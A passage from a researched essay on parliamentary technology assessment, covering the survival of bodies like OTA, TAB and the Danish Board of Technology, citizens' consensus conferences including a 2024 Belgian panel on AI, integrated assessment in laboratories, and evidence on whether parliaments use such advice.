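OPECST, founded in 1983, is the oldest of these bodies still operating. Five of EPTA's six founding bodies still serve their parliaments in roughly the same role. The exception is the Danish Board of Technology, which became a foundation in 2012 after the government withdrew its support. This is a good record for small offices unknown to many politicians, but it provides little evidence about which design is most likely to survive.

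Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez compared eight bodies in 2003. Since then, one of the five instrumental offices (the Flemish one) has closed, and one of the three discursive institutes (the Danish one) has closed in its old form. The instrumental offices therefore look slightly safer, but this depends on one government's decision. If the Danish board had kept its funding, the discursive institutes would look safer instead.

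A founding law has not reliably protected these bodies. OPECST has one, but OTA and IST had one too and were closed. Neither POST, which began as a private trial sponsored by members of parliament, nor TAB has a law of its own, yet both have lasted more than 35 years. Outside institutes can also lose their funding. In 2003, the government of Baden-Württemberg, the German state where Karlsruhe lies, decided to stop funding its own centre for technology assessment.

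Italy and Greece come closest to a fair comparison, because both parliaments set up assessment committees in 1997, according to a 1999 ITAS list. Both committees were small and not very active at first. The Greek one has survived and took over EPTA's presidency in January 2026, as TATuP reported. The Italian one has disappeared, and *Science Advice to Parliament in the Italian Ecosystem for Science Advice* (2026) discusses what it would take to revive such a body. Because the two committees were so similar, their different outcomes suggest that local politics mattered more than design.

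Survival is also a poor measure of quality, because an office can last either because it is useful or because it is cheap and avoids controversy. Researchers have mostly studied countries where an office exists, as Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez point out, and they rarely include failed attempts like the Walloon one in the comparison.

The cases show more clearly what a parliament loses when it ends an arrangement. Congress has spent three decades arguing about how to replace OTA. The Flemish researchers could move to VITO, but only after months of uncertainty about whether their work would continue. If the Bundestag or the Austrian parliament let its contract lapse, the institute holding the contract would keep at least some of the staff and their knowledge. A contract is therefore easier to end than an office with its own staff, and easier to restore.

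## How did citizens come to take part in assessment, and what did it change?

OTA and TAB relied mainly on experts and organised interests. In 1987, the Danish Board of Technology convened a small panel of citizens with no special knowledge of gene technology, who publicly questioned experts on the subject and then wrote the report. This method, the consensus conference, became the best-known kind of participatory technology assessment, in which citizens or affected groups help to judge a technology. By 1998, organisers had tried it in about ten countries. Panel members usually felt they had learned a good deal, but most of the evidence that such panels changed a law or a policy comes from Denmark.

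### Why ask people who are not experts?

An assessment has to cover what a technology will do and whether those effects are acceptable. A geneticist can estimate how often a test for a hereditary disease gives a wrong result. But her training doesn't equip her to judge whether an insurer should be allowed to see a patient's result, and her opinion on that counts no more than anyone else's.

Facts and values are often hard to separate in practice. At the first American consensus conference, in 1997, one of the planners concluded from the testimony that there was no evidence that computers helped schoolchildren learn, so buying them would waste money. The citizens heard the experts too and still wanted computers in every school. Guston (1998) points out in *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* that the planner assumed only better learning could justify the expense. The panel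 may have applied a different standard, since parents might want their children to be able to use a computer even if it does nothing for their grades.

In *Telecommunications and the future of democracy*, Sclove (2001) reports the usual argument against involving lay people, that they lack both the competence and the passion. The panels provide evidence against this. A harder objection is that voters already elect a parliament to make value judgements. But unelected staff and experts often make such judgements before a report reaches parliament, for instance when choosing which effects to study.

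### The Danish Board of Technology

Denmark's parliament, the Folketing, set up the Board as a temporary body in 1986 and made it permanent in 1995. According to EPTA, its founders expected it to inform public debate, support parliament and build on action research, in which researchers work with the people they study.

The 1995 Act let the Board choose its own methods but required it to emphasise those that involved members of the public directly. It also barred members of parliament from the governing board, which decided what to study. The research minister chose the chair and three members, and the other seven seats went to nominees of trade unions, employers, local government, research councils and similar groups. In Germany, the 1986 plan had failed partly because it would have given people from outside parliament even a share of control. The Danish arrangement gave the Board links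 across society, but no politician shared responsibility for its work.

### How a consensus conference works

In 1977, the US National Institutes of Health began holding conferences at which medical experts tried to settle disputes, starting with one over breast cancer screening. The Danes adapted the idea by putting lay people in the experts' place and having the experts answer their questions.

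A planning committee defines the subject and recruits a panel of 12 to 16 people, the size Perko (2025) gives for the Danish model. Accounts of recruitment differ. Guston writes that the early European conferences relied on people answering advertisements, while Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation, describes the Danish panels as selected by lot. People could decline in both cases, so the panels probably attracted those interested in public affairs.

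The panel meets for two preparatory weekends to learn about the subject and work out its questions. It then chooses experts from a list supplied by the committee, according to Marris and Joly's *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999). Professional facilitators run the discussions and try to give everyone a fair chance to speak.

The conference is open to the public, and the experts answer the panel's questions for two days. On the second day, the citizens can cross-examine all the experts together and use one expert's answers to challenge another's. The panel then withdraws for about 24 hours to write its conclusions and recommendations, without settling disagreements by majority vote. The report goes to parliament and the press. For example, a Danish conference on genetically modified food, held from 12 to 15 March 1999, had a panel of 14.

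### An American conference from start to finish

The first consensus conference in the United States is one of the few that anyone has evaluated closely. A group of universities, foundations and campaigners held it at Tufts University near Boston in April 1997, 18 months after OTA closed. It dealt with telecommunications and the future of democracy and cost about $64,000.

The organisers obtained 2,000 random phone numbers, and students called about half of them. The calls produced 125 possible participants, nine of whom joined the panel. The staff found six more people through posters and community groups to get a better mix of race, age, education and experience with computers. Each of the 15 received $100 a day for seven days' work.

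During the preparatory weekends, the citizens decided to cover internet access, lifelong education, rules on content and standards, and how to govern the new technologies. The staff contacted about 100 experts and chose 16, seven of them from companies. There was too little money to keep all the experts there throughout, so the panel never cross-examined them together. Sclove, who helped plan the event, called this unfortunate. In a four-page statement presented on the third day, the panel said that telecommunications companies should give up part of their profits to make the technology more widely accessible.

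Seven to nine months later, Guston's students interviewed 37 people, including 14 of the 15 panelists and most of the experts and planners. They asked whether the panel had affected any public decision, changed how policymakers thought, or taught the participants anything. Nobody could name a law, budget or regulation that the panel had influenced. Three congressional staff members had received the report, but none said they had learned anything about telecommunications from it.

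The citizens had gained more. Nine of the 14 said they had learned "some" or "a lot" about telecommunications, and ten had since advised family, friends or neighbours about it. All 14 said they would very likely join another panel. But only four felt better able to influence public policy, and five were dissatisfied with their own report. No one tested the panelists' knowledge before and after the panel, so the interviews are better evidence that they valued the experience than of how much they learned.

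Several things limited the panel's influence. Congress had passed a major telecommunications law the year before, and no committee or agency had asked for the panel's advice. A snowstorm kept a *New York Times* reporter away. The organisers told the citizens which issues were coming up for decision, but the citizens chose to discuss others. Letting them set the agenda probably made the process more legitimate but the result less relevant to decision-makers.

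The organisers had mainly wanted to find out whether the method would work in America. Guston accepted this, but warned that repeating the exercise without trying harder to influence policy would be "a cruel hoax on the participants". Twelve years later, *The National Citizens' Technology Forum* (Philbrick and Barandiaran, 2009) presented the first nationwide American conference as another proof of concept. The conference had shown that such an event could run across three time zones, which was useful to know but did not address Guston's concern about policy influence.

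### What the Danish conferences changed

Danish panels had a better chance of being heard, because parliament had created the Board and received the panels' reports. After the 1987 conference, the Folketing decided not to fund gene technology on animals in a research programme. In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) studied how the conferences affected parliament and public debate. According to Guston's summary, Joss reviewed thirteen conferences, traced legislation to a 1989 conference on human genome research, and found that others had influenced debate in parliament and within the parties.

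This is much more than the Boston panel achieved, but it is hard to know how much credit the citizens deserve. Genetic research was already controversial, and worried members might have voted the same way without a panel. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007), a study of a later Danish conference, observes that people regularly treat citizen deliberation on technology as a hallmark of Danish democracy but have asked few empirical questions about it.

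The effect on public debate depends partly on publicity. A British conference on plant biotechnology generated 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, compared with a handful of items about the Boston panel. The British organisers had 18 months to prepare and a full-time press officer.

### How the Board lost its funding

In November 2011, all parties in the Folketing agreed to add DKK 300 million to the 2012 research reserve, partly funded by ending the Board's annual grant of DKK 10.5 million (about €1.4 million). Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill to abolish the Board, followed in February.

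In Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser's *Svar på L 79* (2012), the research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee that the decision was a necessary change of priorities and not a criticism of the Board's work. The Board's own account in EPTA's comparison adds a political explanation. Danish politics had become firmly divided into two blocs, which talked to each other less and had less use for independent assessments, and requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen sharply. The two explanations are compatible. Like OTA, the Board was losing users and had a budget that politicians could cut with little political risk.

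Sclove suggested in 1996 that OTA might have found more defenders if it had involved the public. The Danish case counts against this. The Board had organised citizens' panels for more than twenty years, and its advisory council included unions, employers, and consumer and environmental groups. Østergaard acknowledged that many of the organisations consulted on the bill used the Board's expertise. None of this persuaded any party to stay out of the deal. Consensus conferences were also a slow way to build a following, since the 18 that Denmark had held by 1999 would have had fewer than 300 panelists in total.

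The Board continued as a private foundation from June 2012. The minister insisted that it compete for work on the open market, with no earmarked state money. According to EPTA's *Denmark*, it merged with another participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. It still works with members of parliament, and Mehr Demokratie's *Fewer pigs, more space* reports that it helped run a citizens' assembly on pig farming in 2026. But because it depends on commissions, it is less free than the old Board to study subjects that nobody wants to pay for.

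### World Wide Views

The Board had also tried to involve far more people at once. In September 2009, before the Copenhagen climate summit, it coordinated World Wide Views on Global Warming, in which about 4,000 people in 38 countries took part. It organised a second round, on biodiversity, in 2012. A third, on climate and energy, took place on 6 June 2015, according to ECAST's *Consensus Conference*.

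Groups in each country received the same information, discussed the same questions on the same day and voted on prepared answers. This allowed comparisons between countries, which a single panel of 15 cannot provide. But participants had much less freedom than a consensus conference panel, because the organisers had already written the questions and most of the answers.

The meetings showed that people with very different incomes and education could discuss a global problem in a common format. The meetings' influence is harder to establish, because the Copenhagen summit ended without a binding treaty and it would be very difficult to isolate the effect of a citizens' vote in negotiations among nearly 200 governments.

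### Why TAB stayed mainly with experts

TAB uses participation only to supplement its usual work, in occasional workshops and dialogues. Its profile in EPTA's comparison mentions the idea of gradually making parliamentary technology assessment more of a forum for public deliberation, but also states that there is "no need for radical changes".

The main reason is probably what the Bundestag wanted when it created TAB. In its 1989 justification, which TAB reproduces, the committee treated taking part in the social dialogue as parliament's own task. Parliament needed a permanent adviser because technology was changing faster and its own need for information had grown. Hahn and colleagues accordingly list the German arrangement as shared by parliament and science, and the Danish one as shared by parliament, science and society.

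There are practical reasons too. A consensus conference takes months to prepare, and TAB has a small staff and many topics to cover. The consensus rule may also be an obstacle, because a citizen panel that chooses its own questions could upset the agreement among the parliamentary groups.

### Small panels and loaded questions

Fifteen people cannot represent a country, and one researcher whom Guston quotes called this the "Achilles' heel" of consensus conferences. The Boston organisers admitted that their selection had probably favoured civic-minded people. Defenders can reply that a panel is meant to show what a varied group of people think after hearing the evidence, and which of their concerns the experts had missed, rather than to serve as an opinion poll. That is a good answer as long as nobody presents the result as the will of the people.

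The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects more fundamentally that everyone outside the panel would have to defer blindly to a few people picked at random. This is a strong argument against letting a panel make the decision, but it has less force when the panel advises a parliament, which can reject the advice and has to answer to voters.

Critics also worry that the organisers can steer the result, because they choose the subject, the first speakers and the list of experts. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) explains the usual reply, which is that the citizens set the conference's agenda. The Boston panel partly supports this reply. It heard more experts from companies than from any other sector, but one expert who also helped to plan the event thought the panel's recommendations favoured the public interest over industry.

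But organisers can rule out an answer by how they word the main question. In 2023, the European Commission asked 150 citizens what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". This left little room to ask whether the EU should support virtual worlds at all. Petit and Oleart attended the sessions, and their *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) reports that the panel watched a promotional video from the carmaker Renault without hearing a critical view. Only one of the 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. The Danish Board of Technology belonged to the consortium that ran the Commission's panels, so experience with the Danish model did not prevent the problem.

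Petit and Oleart call this "citizenwashing", meaning the use of citizens to make an existing policy look democratic. They cannot show what the panel would have recommended had it heard other speakers. Still, a panel cannot give much legitimacy to a policy it is not allowed to question.

### Belgium's citizens' panel on AI

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI for the country's presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2024. According to the presidency's official report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 invitations and received 1,170 positive replies, about 7 per cent. From these they drew 60 people by lot, balancing region, language, age, sex and social background, and deliberately included many young people. Three later dropped out.

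The panel met for three weekends between February and April. Its members tried out 15 applications of AI, questioned experts and wrote nine key messages, which they approved almost unanimously. They wanted AI that helps workers without replacing them, a large effort to inform the public, and human oversight of AI systems. They also warned that a few companies were gaining too much power.

The organisers gave the members the same questionnaire at the beginning and the end.

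| Average answer on a scale of 1 to 5 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Citizens drawn by lot can develop a vision on complex issues | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| I trust the European institutions | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The organisers took these figures as confirmation that citizens' panels change the people who take part. But Petit and Oleart, who also observed this panel, report that the organisers found the early sessions too critical of AI and changed their selection of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the sessions. Some of the increase in trust may therefore be due to who was speaking. Most of the 40 or more experts came from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. One of the seven members of the oversight committee worked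 for Microsoft.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel largely supported existing EU policy and the interests of big technology companies. This is too strong a description of what the citizens wrote. They wanted Europe to invest and compete, but also suggested taxing robots and paying artists whose work AI systems imitate, and called monopolies a possible danger to democracy.

The criticism that the panel was only weakly linked to decisions is better founded. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The organisers also asked for a broad vision rather than recommendations, because they feared that technical advice would soon be out of date. They hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which national leaders adopted on 27 June 2024.

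The citizens presented their conclusions on 25 May, about two weeks before Belgian and European elections. *Citizen's panel on AI issues*, the Belgian foreign ministry's account of the event, quotes the prime minister as saying that the results "can feed into" EU policies. A vice-president of the Commission said that they could inspire all levels of government. Neither promised a particular measure or a deadline for replying to the nine messages, although the panel had asked for follow-up. Petit and Oleart found no concrete policy that the panel's work was designed to serve. The messages were also so general that a government that acted on them would find it hard to prove that it had.

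Organisers have continued to hold citizen panels on AI. The EPFL AI Center and the University of Geneva ran a four-day citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland (EPFL AI Center, 2025). In Denmark, Democracy X is asking citizens about an AI assistant for online public services. EPTA's *Citizen labs* lists the project as running from February to December 2026. The Danish participants are judging a specific system that the authorities have not yet introduced, so it should be easier to check whether anyone takes their advice.

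## Can assessment take place while a technology is being made?

Citizens' panels changed who takes part in an assessment, but most still reported after developers had settled much of the design. From the 1980s, some assessors began to work with developers during research and development, so that their findings could change the technology. This is called integrated assessment. (Climate economists use the same name for an unrelated type of computer model.) There is fairly good evidence that integrated assessment of technology changes how some researchers think and work, but much less evidence that it changes what they make.

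### Why advice to lawmakers came too late

The move to assess technologies while they are being made was a response to the dilemma of control, which is that a technology is easiest to change before its effects are clear. Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, argue that basing assessment in offices that advise parliaments made the problem worse. These offices usually needed a request from politicians before they could start, and they were cut off from the laboratories. They could advise society on how to respond to an innovation but had little chance to influence the innovation itself.

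Dutch researchers blamed a division of labour that had grown up since the industrial revolution. Schot's encyclopaedia entry *Constructive Technology Assessment* describes how engineers develop new products without having to think about social effects, and regulators later limit how those products are used. Chimney filters and catalytic converters are typical results. Schot considers them unsatisfactory because they reduce the harm from a design without changing how people produce energy or travel.

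### Constructive technology assessment

In the 1980s, the Rathenau Institute's predecessor helped develop an alternative called constructive technology assessment. Schot and Rip describe it in *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* as a shift from assessing a technology's impacts to broadening its design, development and introduction. In practice, this means that people who will have to live with the technology take part while its designers can still change it.

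Designers always make assumptions about these people. An engineer who builds a ticket machine without a coin slot, for example, assumes that every passenger has a bank card. Schot wants designers to state such assumptions early, so that users and regulators can challenge them. He judges the process by whether participants anticipate social effects, recognise their own assumptions and learn from each other.

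In the 2000s, NanoNed, a Dutch nanotechnology research programme, paid doctoral students and postdocs to try assessing technologies while they were being made. They first spent time in laboratories and at conferences to learn what developers and companies wanted. They then wrote scenarios of how a technology might develop and discussed them in workshops with developers, regulators, possible users and campaign groups.

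One of these studies looked at nanotechnology in food packaging. Producers and retailers were reluctant to invest because they did not know whether consumers would accept the products or how governments would regulate them, so everyone was waiting for someone else to move. The study offered three ways in which this might end:

- Universities and companies work together, but only a few specialised products result.
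- The prospect of strict rules drives out small companies, while large ones welcome the certainty and proceed cautiously.
- A consortium persuades consumer organisations and risk researchers to join, which wins it public legitimacy and money for research on better packaging.

The programme held almost twenty workshops. The organisers found some less successful because the participants had little at stake. They thought it was too early to look for improvements in the technology, and did not expect anyone to be able to attribute such improvements to a workshop. Schot argues that the process should lead to fewer unwanted effects, but this is a prediction, and a developer could consult everyone and still produce something harmful.

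### Real-time technology assessment

David Guston, who had evaluated the Boston citizens' panel, and Daniel Sarewitz proposed a broader programme that would run alongside the research from the start. Their example was nanotechnology, including artificial crystals with tiny pores that might one day float through polluted air and trap pollutants.

Assessors would begin by studying how people had responded to similar technologies, such as genetically modified organisms. They would also identify the laboratories working on the crystals, and use surveys and media analysis to find out what worried the public, perhaps the thought of inhaling the crystals. Finally, they would write a scenario of the likely effects and ask researchers and members of the public to revise it together.

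The assessors would then follow what happened. If the researchers chose different questions or applications, and the technology developed as in the revised scenario, this would count as evidence that the discussions had worked. Writing the first scenario down in advance makes this claim easier to test than Schot's, but the researchers might have changed course anyway. Guston and Sarewitz suggested funding the work with a small share of each research programme's budget, as the United States already did for research on the ethics of genetics.

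Guston later helped lead Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a project that tested a narrower version of the idea. Ten doctoral students from the social sciences and humanities each joined two laboratories, according to the project report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2012). The students regularly took a researcher through four questions about an upcoming decision: what the decision was, what to consider in making it, what else the researcher could do, and what would probably follow.

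Many researchers at first denied that they made decisions. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here." *What happens in the Lab* (Schuurbiers, 2011) describes a doctoral student in Delft who had to choose between putting a human gene and a mouse gene into a micro-organism. He had discussed the technical side with his supervisors, but not whether using a human gene was morally acceptable. When questioned in the exercise, he said that he had chosen the mouse gene partly because it felt safer, and that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. His supervisors had not heard this reason before, and the exercise did not change his choice.

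### European funding and ITAS's own projects

The European Union tried to spread this kind of thinking through its research funding. A 2007 programme that Schuurbiers quotes encouraged researchers to consider society "from the very beginning" of their work, and in 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. The idea became known as responsible research and innovation, and the Commission applied it across Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Its aims are for researchers to think ahead about effects, question their own assumptions, involve other people and respond to what they learn. These are aims more than a procedure, so much depends on how each project carries them out.

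An early example of assessment during research comes from Frontiers, an EU-funded network of nanotechnology institutes. One doctoral researcher spent several years visiting its laboratories and meetings, helped plan its future research and ran scenario workshops. Nanotechnology researchers were suspicious of such visitors in 2004 but gradually came to welcome them, mainly because of outside concern about risks and calls for responsible development.

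Funding rules alone may achieve little. The researchers Schuurbiers worked with told him that neither their ethics courses nor their funders' ethics requirements had made them think about their work in this way.

ITAS has used the STIR exercises in CORAERO, a research consortium funded by Germany's Helmholtz Association that studies how the coronavirus spreads through the air and how to clean the air efficiently. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes work with five early-career researchers in virology, physics and engineering between September 2023 and February 2024. Each was to complete one exercise a week for twelve weeks and have the same interview before and after, but one dropped out after five weeks.

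At the start, one participating researcher thought talking to the public took time away from the laboratory. By the end, the researcher found the public's reactions encouraging and planned to take part in the institute's open day. Another participant at first named only project partners and companies as having a stake in the work, but later added people who use public spaces.

ITAS also runs real-world laboratories, in which researchers and residents try out changes together in the places those changes would affect. Since the early 2010s it has run one in Karlsruhe's Oststadt district, called Quartier Zukunft – Labor Stadt (District Future – Urban Lab), to study more sustainable ways of living in a city. Residents can point out problems that no one would notice in an office or a workshop. But the people who volunteer may be unusually keen, and an arrangement that works with researchers on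 hand may fail in another district without them.

### Did the technology change?

The STIR studies offer the most specific evidence, because the assessors were there when the researchers changed something.

| Reported change | Source | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Several researchers started wearing their lab coats again | Schuurbiers | Safety at work |
| A researcher stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste | Fisher and Guston | Waste disposal |
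| A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients | Fisher and Guston | Contact with the public |
| A researcher testing whether nanoparticles from dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet cycle to the dry cycle, with more revealing results | Fisher and Guston | The experiment |
| A researcher looked for ways to make a product more cost-effective, so that more people could have it | Yaddanapudi and colleagues | Possibly the product |
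| A researcher redistributed project money within the group | Yaddanapudi and colleagues | Management |

Some of these changes matter. Without such a change, the detergent study could have missed a way for people to swallow nanoparticles. But only the search for a more cost-effective product directly concerns the design of a technology, and Yaddanapudi and colleagues do not report whether it succeeded. None of the three sources describes a finished product that turned out differently because an assessor was in the laboratory.

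It is also hard to know how much of the change the exercises caused. Schuurbiers interviewed four other researchers as controls, but the changes he describes come from the four he worked with closely, and he doesn't compare the two groups' final answers. Yaddanapudi and colleagues had no control group, and they admit they could not neatly separate the effect of the exercises from ordinary professional development over twelve weeks. Their follow-up ended with the last interview, so they could not see whether the participants kept their resolutions. One laboratory director told Schuurbiers a year and a half later that some changes had lasted and others had not. He thought they lasted only when they fitted what the student already wanted from the research.

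Most of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. Erik Fisher developed it, led the STIR project and co-wrote the ITAS study, and Schuurbiers was one of the project's ten students. Their observations may still be right, and they do report failures, but a study by an independent team with a proper comparison group would be more convincing.

The method also depends on the researchers still having choices to make, so even work inside a project can come too late. In a clinical trial, departing from the agreed protocol can bias the results. When a social scientist tried the exercises midway through one trial, they led to relatively small changes.

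Outside pressure may have a bigger effect than a visitor in the laboratory. In a response to Schuurbiers, Wynne argues that transgenics research changed direction mainly because of the public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, when protesters destroyed publicly funded field tests. Social scientists took part in that debate, but he does not think they were the main cause. The two influences can work together, as when concern about risks made nanotechnology researchers more willing to listen. Without that concern, developers can enjoy talking with a visitor without changing their work.

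### The cost of being a guest

An assessor in a laboratory depends on the people who work there. Schuurbiers writes that he was a guest and could not let his criticism damage good relations. He would have had no authority to insist if he and his hosts had seriously disagreed about what was right. He found that researchers were more willing to discuss ethics if he helped them with their work, for instance by suggesting a better experiment. This gives an assessor a reason to be useful and agreeable, which may not be what the public needs.

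Assessors can also depend on funding from the programmes they study. NanoNed paid for its own assessors, and CORAERO funded the study of its researchers, although Yaddanapudi and colleagues state that the funder had no say in it. The Academy's panel warned of this conflict of interest in 1969, and evaluators who work inside AI companies face it too.

The findings may also stay private. Most of the projects Schuurbiers observed relied mainly on private funding, and his discussions with researchers touched on how confidentiality agreements limit what they can publish. Yaddanapudi and colleagues removed details that could identify their participants, including their field, and let them read the draft before publication. This is good research ethics and probably made the participants more candid, but without those details an outsider cannot tell which product a finding concerns, which a parliament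 would need to know.

Developers may use the assessor mainly to avoid opposition. Guston and Sarewitz wanted early warning of public fears that could stop a project. A developer who learns that people are afraid of breathing in artificial crystals might redesign them or just advertise them differently. An assessor who reports only to the developer has few ways to make a redesign more likely.

Unlike TAB's studies, this work has no elected body as its client. In a laboratory, the assessor and the researchers choose the questions, and members of parliament may never learn the answers. The work also depends on laboratories agreeing to take part, so developers with something to hide are the least likely to be assessed.

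### What it can give a parliament

An assessor who has worked with developers can tell a parliamentary office which design choices are still open and roughly for how long. Office staff would find this hard to learn from published papers, which describe finished work. ITAS is well placed to pass on such knowledge because its researchers work in development projects while their colleagues at TAB advise the Bundestag. TAB would still need to check it against other sources and could use only what the project allowed ITAS to share.

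This kind of close work can also uncover gaps in the law. The researcher who stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste had at first called the discussion "a waste of time". He then called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous waste, but the group could not settle it. He and the visiting student concluded that such talks can be valuable because they reveal policy problems visible only from inside a laboratory.

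Integrated assessment cannot replace advice to parliament. Guston and Sarewitz wanted assessment to spread beyond Congress, but did not argue that Congress could do without an office of its own. A team inside one project is badly placed to judge whether the project should go ahead at all, or whether public money would be better spent on a rival technology. And while the nanomaterials group could change its own habits, only a legislature or a regulator could require every other laboratory to do the same.

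## Do parliaments use the advice?

Members of parliament use the advice, though more often to understand a subject than to write a law. Reports sometimes affect a decision directly, but this is hard to prove. Most of the evidence consists of examples chosen by people who ran or supported the offices, and some of the best-known look weaker when one checks what eventually happened.

### Why influence is hard to trace

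According to EPTA's account of TAB, bills never quote the sources that inspired them. A member who learned something from a TAB report may repeat it in committee two years later without remembering the source. She will also have heard from ministries, lobbyists, colleagues and journalists, some of whom read the same report. If parliament passes a law that resembles one of TAB's options, TAB may have persuaded the members, or it may have described a solution that most specialists already favoured.

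The TAMI project, in which European assessment institutes compared their work, adds that a single study rarely introduces a completely new idea. A study's main purpose is to bring together what different groups know and want. The influence of even a very good report is hard to trace because most of its content also exists elsewhere.

Politicians also pick out whatever parts of a report help them in a negotiation. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) reprints a tribute in which Amo Houghton, the chairman of OTA's board, described OTA's pride when both sides of a dispute cited its work. This had just happened in the debates over the North American Free Trade Agreement and over Oregon's health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It is good evidence that both sides found OTA credible, but not that OTA changed anyone's mind, since each side may have been looking for support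 for a view it already held.

### Knowledge, opinions and actions

The TAMI project defined impact as a change in what the relevant people know, think or do about a technology.

- **Knowledge:** members learn what a technology can do, who supports or opposes it, or how well existing policies work.
- **Opinions:** a subject reaches the political agenda, opponents start talking to each other, or members consider an option they had ignored.
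- **Actions:** the government funds new research, parliament changes how it makes a decision, or it passes a law.

These effects need not come in that order. A workshop at the start of a study can change a member's mind before anyone has written a report. An office has much less control over actions than over knowledge. It can inform people and organise a debate, but it has no methods for winning a vote, and members would consider any attempt illegitimate.

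TAMI also distinguishes impact from success and resonance, which offices often report instead. Success depends on who is judging, so an office whose clients are pleased may call itself successful without having changed anything. Resonance is any visible reaction, such as a newspaper article or a mention in a debate.

The few interview studies available to TAMI, including a 1978 study from the University of Michigan, found effects mainly on knowledge and opinions. Politicians reported seeing connections they had missed or changing their priorities, but they did not use a report as a guide to action. TAMI does not give the number of interviewees, so it is hard to know how widely this finding applies.

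The scheme's definition of impact is easy to satisfy, which weakens it as a test of value. Most of the partners that ITAS lists on its page for the project, *Technology Assessment in Europe. Between Method and Impact (TAMI)*, carried out technology assessment themselves. Under their definition, an office can claim an impact whenever a member of parliament learns something. That may be fair, since informing members is the office's job, but a parliament deciding whether to keep paying for the office would want to know how many members learned something and whether it mattered.

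### Three TAB studies and what became of them

Grunwald, who heads TAB, names three studies with unusually direct results.

The first was on nanotechnology. By his account, it led the research committee to initiate a 2003 resolution in which the Bundestag called on the government to support research into the possible health risks of nanomaterials. In TAMI's terms, members learned that important knowledge was missing and then acted. The claim is believable because the same committee had commissioned the study.

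The resolution called for research, but that does not show that any followed. Finding out what it achieved would require comparing the government's spending on these risks before and after it, and checking what the ministry had already planned. TAB was also not the only source of concern, as the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, was calling for a moratorium on new nanomaterials at about the same time. TAMI notes that politicians who cannot agree may ask for more research in order to postpone a decision. But so little was known about the risks in 2003 that asking for more research was reasonable.

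The second study, published in 2011, examined a power cut lasting many days across several regions. It concluded that many people would die within a few days. Grunwald credits it with a critical review of civil protection and with measures to better protect the public and its infrastructure. He does not say what the measures were or who took them. Disaster-planning authorities would have been responsible for much of the work, so a search of legislation alone would probably miss this influence of TAB's.

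Those authorities had other reasons to review their plans. In November 2005, heavy snow brought down power lines in the Münsterland, in north-western Germany, and cut off about 250,000 people, some of them for days. To look for the study's influence, an evaluator could compare emergency plans from before and after 2011, especially on problems that the study described but the Münsterland had not experienced.

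The third study was about the switch between winter and summer time. Grunwald writes that Germany's Christian Democrats passed it to the European Parliament through the European People's Party, their group there. He says it led in 2019 to "the abolition of Central European Summer Time", subject to the member states agreeing on a timetable.

On 26 March 2019, the European Parliament voted by 410 to 192, with 51 abstentions, to end the clock changes in 2021 and let each country choose permanent summer or winter time. The vote set out Parliament's position on a proposal that national governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, also had to approve. They never agreed on it, and Europeans still change their clocks twice a year.

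It is also unclear how much the study contributed to the vote. In September 2018 the European Commission had proposed ending the clock changes, after a public consultation that drew 4.6 million replies, 84 per cent of them in favour. Members of the European Parliament therefore knew that the idea was popular without TAB's help. The study may have given some of them better arguments, which would count as an effect on knowledge or opinions, but the clock changes have not yet ended.

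Grunwald does not present these cases as typical. He thinks most studies influence members indirectly, especially when a technology is new and the parties have not yet taken positions on it. TAMI reached a similar conclusion. Once companies have invested and parties have taken sides, few people want to reopen the question. An office is therefore most likely to be heard when it has the fewest facts, which is Collingridge's dilemma again.

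### How much money did OTA save?

OTA's supporters went further and claimed that the office had paid for itself. In a letter to the board's final meeting in October 1995, Senator Edward Kennedy wrote that OTA had saved the government money "many times over", but he gave no figures.

Clyde Behney, an assistant director of OTA, gave an example from 1989, when health organisations and members of Congress wanted Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, to pay for cholesterol screening. OTA found that this would cost $5 billion and that nobody could show it would make older people healthier. Congress turned the proposal down. Behney estimated that the money saved could have kept OTA running for 90 years.

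Behney's figures of $5 billion and 90 years are inconsistent. Closing OTA saved $22 million a year, according to *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (Los Angeles Times, 1995). At that rate, $5 billion would have funded OTA for more than 200 years, and 90 years would have cost about $2 billion. Behney may have counted only part of the $5 billion, but he did not explain how he got from one figure to the other.

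More seriously, the estimate credits OTA with the whole sum, which would be right only if Congress had been certain to approve the screening without OTA's report. Jerry Taylor of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that OTA's opinions on such savings were "far from unique". Taylor wanted the office closed, but his point is fair, because Congress might have heard the same advice from someone else or rejected the screening as too expensive. The saving was also temporary, since Medicare began to cover cholesterol tests in 2005.

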